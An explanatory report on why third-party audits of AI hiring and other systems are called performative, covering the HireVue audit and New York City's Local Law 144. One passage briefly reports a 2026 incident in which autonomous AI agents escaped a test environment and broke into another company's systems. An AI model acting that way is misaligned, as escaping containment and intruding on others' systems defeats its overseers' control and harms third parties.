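# Why third-party audits of AI systems are called performative, and what would hold companies to account instead

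## What is a third-party audit of an AI system, and what is it for?

An algorithmic audit assesses an automated system, or the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria, with the aim of holding someone to account for the result. It is a third-party audit when the assessor comes from outside the company that built or uses the system. Companies and public agencies use automated systems for tasks such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and choosing what people see on social media. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points to recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union that require audits or related assessments. New York City's law, for instance, requires employers to commission a bias audit of the software they use in hiring. Critics call many of these audits performative, meaning that they look like scrutiny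 but are unlikely to detect harm or change what the company does.

An audit has a target, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. Suppose a bank uses software to score loan applications and refuses any that fall below a cut-off score. The target is the software together with the cut-off. Somebody has to choose the criterion, which might be that approval rates for men and women with similar incomes, debts and repayment records differ by no more than three percentage points. The evidence is a year of the bank's decisions. If the bank lent to 70% of the men and 61% of the women with comparable finances, the gap is nine points and the auditor concludes that the system fails. If 8,000 of those applicants were women, 720 more of them would have received loans at the men's approval rate.

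*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against explicit expectations, for the sake of accountability. Its survey of academic audits left out papers that studied fairness in the abstract rather than in a particular system. But *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found that people often use "audit" interchangeably with "evaluation", "impact assessment", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults).

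Authors disagree on whether an auditor sees inside the system. Danaé Metaxa, a co-author of the book *Auditing AI*, said in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* that an audit probes a system and measures its outputs without direct access to its internals. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write about the companies with the most capable models and use the title's term only for work based on deep access to information that the company keeps private.

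### Who counts as a third party

The terms first-, second- and third-party audit come from older kinds of auditing, such as checks on how a factory manages quality. In ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the current international standard, a first-party audit is an internal one. In a second-party audit, a customer or another interested outsider audits an organisation, typically a supplier. Third-party audits include certification and the audits that statutes and regulators require. A certifier therefore counts as a third party even though its client pays for the audit.

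Several researchers on AI look at the contract instead. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, call an auditor second-party if the company hires it, and third-party only if there is no contract at all. Birhane and colleagues use two categories, internal and external, and put everyone with a contract in the internal one. That includes the "independent auditors" whom the EU's Digital Services Act obliges the largest online platforms to engage. The invented bank's auditor changes its label accordingly:

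| Who audits the bank | ISO | Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own risk team | First party | First party | Internal |
| A firm the bank pays to certify it | Third party | Second party | Internal |
| A newspaper, uninvited | No clear place | Third party | External |

The label "third-party" matters because it helps companies sell their products. Pymetrics, a candidate-screening company, contracted two academics, Wilson and Mislove, to audit it. They examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that many members of the research community where the study appeared signed an open letter against it. They objected that pymetrics was marketing a "third-party audit" that it had funded and several of its employees had co-written. The Italian accreditation body ACCREDIA (2019) also listed the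 clients who pay a certifier as a potential threat to the certifier's impartiality.

It seems more useful to treat independence as a matter of degree. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) sets out a scale that runs from self-review, to review by a second team under the same management, to review by a separate organisation that the auditee pays, where it places most third-party algorithmic audits today. The highest level is an auditor that someone other than the auditee appoints and pays, and that has enforceable access rights. Bogen asks the more practical questions of whether the developer controls which systems the assessor looks at, what the assessor may ask, and whether anyone else sees the findings. Below, "third-party audit" still means an audit by any outside body, whoever pays.

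An audit that a company commissions differs greatly in practice from an investigation it didn't invite. The best-known uninvited investigation is by journalists at ProPublica, who examined a system that scored criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. They showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Academics, civil liberties groups and regulators have done similar work. These investigators choose their own questions and can publish the answers, but they usually have to work without the company's data, and Birhane and colleagues add that companies can retaliate against them or ignore them. A commissioned auditor is more likely to get access, but on terms the company has helped to write.

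### Checking procedures and checking results

A process audit checks whether a company follows its procedures, while an outcome audit measures how the system affects people. The invented bank could pass the first and fail the second. It might have a written fairness policy, a committee that met four times last year and a signed test report from before the launch. A process auditor could read the documents, interview the committee's chair, perhaps repeat one of the tests, and find everything in order even though the nine-point gap remained.

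*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) traces the process approach to financial reporting and IT controls. Auditors using this approach inspect records, watch procedures, question staff, seek confirmation from outsiders and repeat checks themselves. This works less well for a system whose behaviour depends on its users than for a ledger, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow unless somebody changes it. The paper proposes simulating users instead, then recording and analysing the system's responses. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an outside audit of the advertising that TikTok shows to minors, likewise starts from the people affected, with a definition of an audit that centres on harm to their rights and interests.

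Outcome audits also have weaknesses. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that the vast majority of outside studies of platforms infer an algorithm's behaviour from its outputs, using scraped data, fake accounts or volunteers, so they reveal a good deal about effects but little about causes. An outsider who found the bank's gap could not tell whether it came from the training data or the cut-off. Some dangers don't show up in outputs at all. Brundage and colleagues argue that an AI company can do harm with a model it never releases, or by letting someone steal one, so auditors must also examine security and internal decision-making. Process audits are therefore useful, but readers can mistake a pass on procedure for a pass on results. There are many opportunities for this mistake, since Birhane and colleagues found that regulators' audits tend to be procedural.

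### From a finding to a consequence

Writers on accountability in computing often use a model from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. In this model, an actor owes an account of its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) points out that when the law requires an audit, the forum is the regulator who receives it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) says there is no accountability without a sanction. It also adds a stage that others tend to omit, changing the AI system itself, because the purpose of accountability is to improve future conduct.

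An audit is only the first step in holding a company to account. Diakopoulos (2026) writes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit produces information that forums must then work to understand, use and apply, and nothing guarantees that they will. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) goes a little further and treats the consequences as part of the same process as the audit. On either view, an auditor has to make a finding, some body has to receive it, that body needs the power to demand an answer, and a bad answer has to lead to consequences. The audit of the invented bank can fail at any of these points.

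An audit may end before it produces a finding. If the contract covers the software but not the cut-off, and the bank hands over scores but not decisions, the auditor can't see the gap. A 2026 case shows how restrictive such terms can be. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

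If the bank's auditor does find the gap, the report may go to the bank's lawyers under a confidentiality clause, and neither the applicants nor the financial regulator will hear of it. Withholding results was common when Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed auditors for their 2022 study. Of 43 auditors, 16 said they lacked the ability to publish a report, and only four supplied a link to any audit results.

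Now suppose a newspaper obtains the figures and prints them. The public is a forum of a sort and can embarrass the bank, but the bank can decline to comment. A regulator may be able to insist on an answer, depending on its powers. Birhane and colleagues contrast two public bodies. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office can decide for itself whom to audit and can impose penalties, and it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes influential guidance on AI risk but cannot enforce it. The quality of the evidence also matters, because the bank's natural reply is to attack the method. Diakopoulos observes that the fewer faults a company can find in an audit, the less room it has to dispute what the audit means.

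The last place to stop is the consequence. The bank might reply that it replaced the software in the spring, so that the figures describe a system no longer in use and the regulator has to begin again. Or it might pay a fine and keep the cut-off, which would be a sanction without a repair, and the 720 women would be no better off. In the 2022 survey 28 of 43 auditors, or 65%, said that they lacked a commitment from the auditee to deal with problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that the auditee did not make. (That is the share of auditors with at least one such experience. It does not mean that companies ignored four-fifths of the advice.)

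### The field in 2022 and since

That survey was part of a wider scan of the field, which is now dated but still gives the fullest picture of how auditors saw their own work. Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey replies, mostly from the United States. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit. Just 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, and the head of internal audit at one social media company said there were "literally no standards".

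Of those who replied, 95% wanted the law to require audits, but they split almost evenly on whether it should define an audit. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing firm Parity, feared that a requirement without a definition would bring in a rush of disingenuous businesses to meet it. Cathy O'Neil, who ran another auditing firm, feared that the law would define audits too narrowly. New York had passed its law by then but had not yet begun to apply it, so neither had much evidence to judge by.

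Demand for audits now comes partly from the law, but the conditions under which auditors work have changed less. Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for organisations that test AI systems, reported in January 2026 that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When an AI company gives assessors non-public access, it usually negotiates an individual contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and the publication of the results. They also warn of an "expectations gap", a financial auditing term for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor's mandate covers.

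The same authors cite testing by the British and American governments' AI institutes that found safety problems in models before release, when they were easier to fix, and the developers fixed them. Such results may not be typical. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, compared them with the work of journalists, regulators and others, and concluded that only a subset of audits lead to the accountability they aim for.

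Many proposals for improvement address the points where the bank's audit stopped. This report uses "operational accountability" to mean three duties that bind a company while its system is in use: to give outsiders access, to monitor the system's results and to repair faults. The literature has no settled definition of the phrase, and *Accountability Capture* (2025) notes that conceptions of accountability vary across institutions and fields. Under these duties, the bank would show an auditor its decisions as well as its scores, and would measure the gap every month. If the gap passed three points, the bank would have to close it, and prove that it had, by a set date.

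## What do critics mean when they call these audits performative?

The complaint comes from the study of accounting. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), Michael Power, who taught accounting at the London School of Economics, traced the spread of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that people expected more of audits than audits could deliver. Organisations recast their performance in formal terms that an auditor could check, and their internal controls took on a public role. He argued that an audit could therefore distort an organisation's work while giving assurance of doubtful value.

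Power did not want to get rid of audits. He wrote in The Independent in 1994 that business and the public sector tend towards fraud and waste without strict external oversight. He objected that Britain had stretched a narrow idea of auditing too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability. Bogdanor, in *In checking, we trust*, a review of the book, highlighted one of these, politicians' accountability to voters.

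*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) lists three weaknesses that critics found in *The Audit Society*. The book concentrated on the UK, had no theory of why the effects of auditing persist, and tended to "sample on the dependent variable". This last criticism means that it chose cases because they showed the effect, which makes it impossible to tell how common the effect is. Much of the writing on AI audits has the same sampling problem, since it keeps returning to a few notorious cases. The survey by Birhane and colleagues partly avoids this by starting from a broad collection of audits.

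Critics of AI companies were already talking about "ethics washing" when commercial audits of algorithms began to attract attention. In VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* (January 2021), Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing firm Parity, feared that some auditors would sell companies ethics washing under the guise of auditing. Goodman and Trehu (2022) used the narrower term "audit washing" in the title of their report, *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, which the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, published in November 2022. According to Computer Weekly's summary, *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices*, a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst deflects attention from the harm it should reduce. Companies were either assessing themselves or having outsiders assess them against the companies' own goals.

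Goodman and Trehu thought common standards would help. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 essay published through the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that better metrics and more rigorous audits would not fix the problem, because passing an audit protects a company from further scrutiny whether or not its system is just. The essay proposes giving the people affected a share in designing and governing the system, including the power to refuse it.

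### The HireVue audit

Most of these criticisms came up in a dispute over HireVue, a company whose software scores job applicants on recorded video answers and games. More than 700 companies used its products by January 2021. According to VentureBeat, a HireVue executive had said in 2019 that facial analysis could account for 10% to 30% of competency scores, and an AI ethics expert had resigned from the company's advisory board. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that HireVue judged applicants with an opaque algorithm and falsely denied using facial recognition.

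HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), Cathy O'Neil's firm, to audit its hiring software in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of the software, the ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored each candidate on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

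ORCAA read HireVue's documentation and asked people how the system could fail them, including HireVue's staff, one of its clients, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA set out their concerns on a grid, discussed with HireVue which were most pressing, and listed steps to address them. For bias in scores, it described HireVue's own tests, which compared groups' pass rates using the four-fifths rule. Under this US rule of thumb, a pass rate below 80% of the highest group's is a warning sign. In ORCAA's example, 75% of men and 70% of women pass, so the ratio is 0.93 and there is no warning.

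The audit did find a problem. The software referred about 5% of videos to a human scorer because they contained too little material, and the referral rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a main cause. HireVue began to score those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap. (ORCAA's report doesn't show whether the affected candidates then got better or worse scores.) Of the 20 steps in the report, HireVue had taken or begun six before the audit and completed four since. The other ten were in progress or planned, and ORCAA took the company's word for the status of all of them.

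ORCAA acknowledged these limits. It wrote that this was "not a comprehensive audit", that the use case was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business, and that it had left out custom assessments, which predict things like a recruit's future sales. HireVue (2021) was less careful, announcing in a press release on 12 January 2021 that ORCAA had found that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA's sentence had begun "The assessments", which referred to those in the one use case it reported on, and HireVue replaced "The" with its own name. HireVue specified the early-career assessment later in the press release, but called it "a representative use case". HireVue's chief data scientist also called the assessment representative in a blog post, *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021).

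Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, became the leading critic. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* faults the audit for relying on documents and conversations. ORCAA had not independently analysed HireVue's data, directly evaluated its models, or covered the kinds of model most likely to be biased. Engler also objected that HireVue had misrepresented the result and released the report only to readers who accepted a nondisclosure agreement. Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, a body that trains AI auditors, told HR Brew in *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that such work was "a consulting gig" and not an audit.

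HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told VentureBeat that the company had not mischaracterised anything. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Zuloaga said that HireVue had been open to any type of audit and had not limited access, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use case. But Engler, in an op-ed that Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, wrote that ORCAA had clearly proposed broader examinations. In its report, ORCAA says only that it encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case, and O'Neil declined to comment, so it remains unclear who kept the audit narrow.

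The audit had little to do with the change that mattered most to HireVue's critics, the removal of facial analysis. HireVue had stopped building it into new assessments in early 2020, though older models kept it until their annual reviews. Parker attributed the decision to bad publicity and an internal finding that the feature added too little. HireVue later dropped its analysis of vocal tone as well, after customers raised what Parker described to TechTarget as "nonspecific concerns". It also commissioned more audits, including one in 2023 that tested for bias by race and gender in combination.

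### The argument and its weak points

The critics' case, put together from several of these authors, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An audit examines what is easy to document.
2. The company shapes the scope and the criteria.
3. People read the result as a wider approval than the auditor gave.
4. Nothing follows from a bad result.
5. So the audit makes the system look more legitimate without making it less harmful.

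HireVue's tests show the problem with relying on documents. They covered gender, age, race and ethnicity, but employers often don't collect data on disability or religion, so ORCAA described the work on those groups as more exploratory. Yet Engler cites evidence that software for analysing language can be biased against people with disabilities. The best defence of relying on documents is that any check needs a record, and software leaves a better one than people do. ORCAA pointed out that many hiring processes depend on individual judgments that are harder to audit. Those judgments are not obviously fairer. Engler also cites a 2017 review of 28 studies, which found that hiring discrimination against African Americans had not changed in 25 years. This is a good reason to start with the documents, but it doesn't show that what they leave out is sound.

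A company's influence over the criteria matters because different measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a tool predicts reoffending for two groups of 1,000 defendants. In both groups, 60% of the people it labels high-risk reoffend, as do 10% of those it labels low-risk, so each label indicates the same risk in either group. If 400 people in the first group reoffend and 200 in the second, the tool must have labeled 600 people high-risk in the first group and 200 in the second. Of those who never reoffend, it wrongly flags 240 out of 600 in the first group (40%) and 80 out of 800 in the second (10%). With correct calculations, an auditor could pass the tool for its equally reliable labels or fail it for its unequal rates of wrongful flags.

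When ProPublica investigated the risk-scoring system COMPAS, it compared wrongful flags, while the system's developer insisted that the scores were equally predictive for all races (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, *Making Algorithms Public*, 2024). According to the theatre essay, an auditor whose client is the company will pick whichever measure the client passes.

Somebody has to choose an audit's criteria, and negotiating with the company can give auditors access that outsiders never get. Pymetrics, for instance, gave its academic auditors internal data as well as its code. Auditors can also turn down work, as Chowdhury told The Markup she had done when companies demanded to review her findings before publication. A company's involvement therefore need not spoil an audit, though an auditing firm that depends on its clients' fees may find it harder to refuse such demands.

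Most of the evidence that people read too much into audits shows companies encouraging them to. HireVue did so with its press release. A Wired report preserved by the AI Incident Database then said that, according to HireVue, the audit showed its software "does not harbor bias". Liz O'Sullivan, then at the monitoring company Arthur, faulted the publicity rather than the audit. She called ORCAA's analysis "very thoughtful" and complained that HireVue had turned it into marketing. Several publications corrected the claim within weeks. They could do so because HireVue was well known and had released the report, but auditors told The Markup that nondisclosure agreements almost always cover their work.

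As for consequences, Chowdhury told VentureBeat that "an audit's just a report", and Engler noted that an auditor who wrongly clears a system will not normally share liability for the discrimination. However, O'Neil's experience suggests that companies do fear a bad result, which would be odd if audits never had consequences. She told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers warned their clients that they would lose "plausible deniability" if they found a problem they couldn't fix. This also means that companies with the worst problems may be the least likely to commission an audit. Kun quotes Mark Bovens as saying that people who expect a bad judgment often change their conduct beforehand, which is a less visible effect.

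One audit was also clearly followed by repairs. In the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female, and found that all three did worse on darker, more feminine faces. Microsoft and IBM accepted the results and promised improvements. Geiger and colleagues report that a follow-up two years later found no significant gap in the systems first tested. But the original study was public and uninvited, so it is weak evidence of what happens after a confidential report to a client.

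The conclusion is therefore too strong as a general statement. Establishing it would require comparing companies that commission audits with similar companies that don't, and none of these critics does so. Engler himself thought the HireVue audit created slightly more transparency than a purely private review. His comparison was Amazon, which found that its own CV-screening tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down without telling the public. A reporter broke the story a few years later.

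### Performative, or honest but limited?

An audit looks performative if it clearly could not have come out badly, or if a bad result clearly would have changed nothing. Either is enough to support the charge, because a fault does as much damage when nobody acts on it as when nobody finds it. A narrow scope is not enough on its own, since every audit leaves something out.

The less likely a faulty system is to fail an audit, the less a buyer learns when a system passes. Suppose half of all hiring systems have a serious fault, and every sound system passes its audit. If the audit catches 90% of the faulty systems, only about 9% of those that pass are faulty. If it catches 10%, about 47% of those that pass are faulty, and a buyer has learned almost nothing. In either case, the auditor could truthfully report finding no problem in a system that passed.

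By this test the Pymetrics audit was serious but narrow. The auditors examined seven models, some of them chosen at random, without telling the company beforehand what they would do. Engler adds that they received their funding before they delivered results and could report publicly. If Pymetrics' checks for bias hadn't worked, the auditors would probably have noticed. But they had agreed not to judge whether the company's games were a sensible way to choose employees, and they did not test combined groups such as Black women, so the audit could not have found fault with Pymetrics on either point.

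HireVue's audit is harder to classify. It could expose problems that people already knew about or feared, as it did with the short answers, but it would probably have missed any fault that didn't show up in HireVue's documents and tests. HireVue made some changes afterwards, but nothing obliged it to make them or to publish an unfavourable report. It seems fairest to call ORCAA's work honest but limited, and HireVue's use of it performative. That puts most of the blame on the company, though an auditor can reduce the risk of such use by controlling how its client quotes the findings.

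### Do audits crowd out stronger measures?

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, makes the more basic objection that even a good audit checks whether a system works properly, when the first question may be whether anyone should use it. In 2023 it argued that audits, impact assessments and access to data were displacing "bright-line rules", which forbid certain practices. Companies can treat an audit as a routine expense, while a ban may force them to shut down the business. AI Now also argued that a policy built on outside scrutiny leaves underfunded researchers, and sometimes the communities affected, to find the harm. It preferred investigations in which a regulator tests a company against a clear legal standard, such as the Australian competition authority's case against the travel site Trivago.

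AI Now has good evidence that industry prefers the softer option. At a congressional hearing in 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce called prescriptive regulation premature and endorsed voluntary frameworks. It's less clear that legislators would have passed bans if audits had not been available. The Markup describes a 2019 bill in Congress that would have required companies to audit their algorithms and fix the bias they found. It never reached a vote. Mutale Nkonde, who helped draft it, wanted an agency like the Food and Drug Administration that could keep a discriminatory algorithm off the market. Audits would then supply the evidence for a ban. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) take a middle position in *Outsider Oversight*, arguing that audits alone are unlikely to produce accountability and that much depends on the institutions around them.

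Geiger and colleagues reply differently, suggesting that even an audit that settles nothing can give the public something to argue about. They count the complaints about HireVue's narrow audit as one such benefit. Their strongest example is *Gender Shades*. The study was designed to measure accuracy, but campaigners used its findings to question whether police should use facial recognition at all, and it strengthened later calls for government agencies to stop using similar technology.

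Geiger and colleagues' other examples are weaker. ShotSpotter, which sells microphones that alert police to gunfire, offered the American Civil Liberties Union a confidential look at its source code but not its data. The ACLU declined, partly because the code alone would not have settled the matter. Researchers at the MacArthur Justice Center examined police records and found that 86% of responses to ShotSpotter alerts over 21 months ended with no reported crime. ShotSpotter commissioned a report that called the records incomplete. Geiger and colleagues concede that these efforts brought no direct change, but argue that they helped activists organise. They also count the Pymetrics audit as a success in building public accountability, because the dispute over it led the conference that published it to require disclosure of conflicts of interest. This improved academic publishing but did nothing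 for the people Pymetrics screened.

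## What happened when New York City made audits of hiring software compulsory?

HireVue and Pymetrics volunteered for their audits, but New York City made yearly audits compulsory for some kinds of hiring software through Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in late 2021. The city was the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, took more than a year to write the detailed rules. They came into force on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. Employers have to publish the results, so researchers have been able to study many of these audits instead of a few notorious ones.

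### What the law requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, software counts only if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling or something similar to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement.

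Whether the law applies therefore depends partly on how the employer uses the software. Suppose two firms license the same program to score CVs. The first interviews everyone who scores above 70, so it needs an audit. The second shows the scores to a recruiter who gives more weight to experience, so it doesn't. An applicant would get the same score at both firms, but only the first would have to show how the program treats different groups.

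An employer that uses a covered tool must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. It must also publish a summary of the latest results on its website and notify candidates in advance that it will use the tool. The employer must state in the notice that candidates can ask for a different selection process, but it need not offer one unless another law requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. These duties apply to employers, not to the software's developers, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction.

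Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. If an audit shows that an employer's software rejects nearly every woman, the law lets the employer keep using it, provided that the employer publishes the figures and notifies candidates. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but other agencies enforce them. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), the reasoning was that applicants would use the results to decide where to apply, employers would worry about their reputations, and a market for audits would gradually spread better practice.

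The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so this one is right at the limit. Auditors have to report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women, but they don't have to report them by age or disability.

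Some tools only score candidates and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of those are men, then 15% of the men and 5% of the women get an interview, and the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

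### Few published audits, and no way to count the missing ones

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The students described the search as frustrating. They clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, and the documents might be in a website's footer, on an FAQ page or among other legal disclaimers.

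The students found no report for some 95% of these employers, but the study can't show how many of them broke the law. An employer with no report on its website might not use such software, or might use it in a way the law doesn't cover. It might have put the report somewhere the students didn't look. Or it might have broken the law because it had never heard of it, was still looking for an auditor, or had commissioned an audit and kept the result to itself. An outsider can't tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the lack of a report proves neither compliance nor a breach.

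Nobody knows how many employers the law covers, so the share that complied is unclear. If only 20 of the 391 employers used covered software, 18 reports would mean that 90% of those 20 had published, but if 200 did, the figure would be 9%. The sample was also limited, since it consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and 124 had no job open in New York City at the time. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices sent only to applicants.

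When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. They may well have been right, because the definition leaves so much for the employer to decide. The definition was also the most disputed part of the law. Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Software companies and hiring platforms called the law too broad and too onerous. Civil society groups wanted to delete the words "substantially assist", which they said would let employers declare themselves exempt, but the words stayed in.

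One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. Nobody can say whether this change helped applicants. The people who now read the CVs may be more or less biased than the software, and no law makes employers publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

Other employers seem to have had audits done and then hidden them. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and declined to post it. A lawyer could easily advise this, because a single continuing violation, at $1,500 a day, would cost at most $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio below 0.8 could serve as evidence in a discrimination suit that costs much more. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories.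 The employer may have stopped using the tool, but it did not answer when the researchers asked.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, tried to collect every audit that employers, software vendors and auditors had published under the law by early November 2024. DCWP keeps no public register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report. Some employers had posted their new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. The researchers could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 to a successor from 2024.

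Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios appeared when the auditor broke the results down by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In Wright and colleagues' smaller collection, only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. Much of the difference could arise because the 53% counts audits, each of which can contain many ratios. An audit that covers every group the law names has 23 ratios: two by sex, seven by race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each had a 2.3% chance of being low, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a tool, particularly if the group is small. Still, quite a few employers published figures they might have preferred to hide.

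Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. Under the law's definition it can't exceed 1, because every group is compared with the group with the highest selection rate, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Most of these came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining results sometimes compared groups with a different one. A job seeker comparing two reports couldn't assume that a ratio of 0.9 meant the same thing in both.

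The data behind the ratios were often a bigger problem. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real candidates. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, and the researchers couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used. One auditor produced test data by giving made-up applicants random scores generated in Python. With enough applicants, random scores will put about half of every group above the median and yield ratios close to 1, however biased the real tool is. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

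Historical data can mislead too, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer screens 450 men and 450 women and advances half of each. A second screens 50 men and 50 women and advances 25 of the men but only 10 of the women, so its own ratio is 0.4. The pooled rates are 250 out of 500 men and 235 out of 500 women, a ratio of 0.94, which the second employer can post on its careers page. Wright and colleagues read the rules as requiring each employer to contribute its own data to the pool, but Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer posting the audit.

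Reports from different companies also contained identical results. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all posted audits of HireVue tools, carried out by DCI, that seemed to draw on the same underlying analyses. This may be legal, since pooling data from several employers could produce identical results, but an applicant to JetBlue would reasonably assume that JetBlue's audit described JetBlue's hiring.

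Some companies still made the kind of claim HireVue had made in 2021. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently left out the numbers of applicants. One auditor passed tools even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

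### How much missing data could change the results

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of at least some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to state how many people they left out for this reason, but not to work out how including them might have changed the results.

Gerchick and colleagues did so by calculating the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have had. For the lowest, they assumed that every unknown applicant belonged to the group and that the tool selected none of them. For the highest, they assumed that every unknown applicant belonged to the group and that the tool selected them all:

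- lowest rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)
- highest rate = (selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

They then divided each by the rate of the most selected group, which they held fixed. Suppose a tool selects 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, another 50 applicants are of unknown race, and the highest rate for any group is 0.5. The reported ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9, which is above 0.8. But the group's lowest possible rate is 45 ÷ 150 = 0.3, which gives a ratio of 0.6, and its highest is 95 ÷ 150 = 0.63, which gives 1.27. The published figure is therefore consistent with either a serious disparity or this group being selected at a higher rate than any other.

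Across the real audits that disclosed how many applicants' backgrounds were unknown, 70% of the ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. That bound rests on a deliberately extreme assumption, that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, which is unlikely. If they instead have the same mix of backgrounds as the known applicants, the share falls to 28%, though Gerchick and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds in practice either. Both percentages are shares of ratios that could be below 0.8, given what the auditors didn't know, and are not estimates of how many tools are biased.

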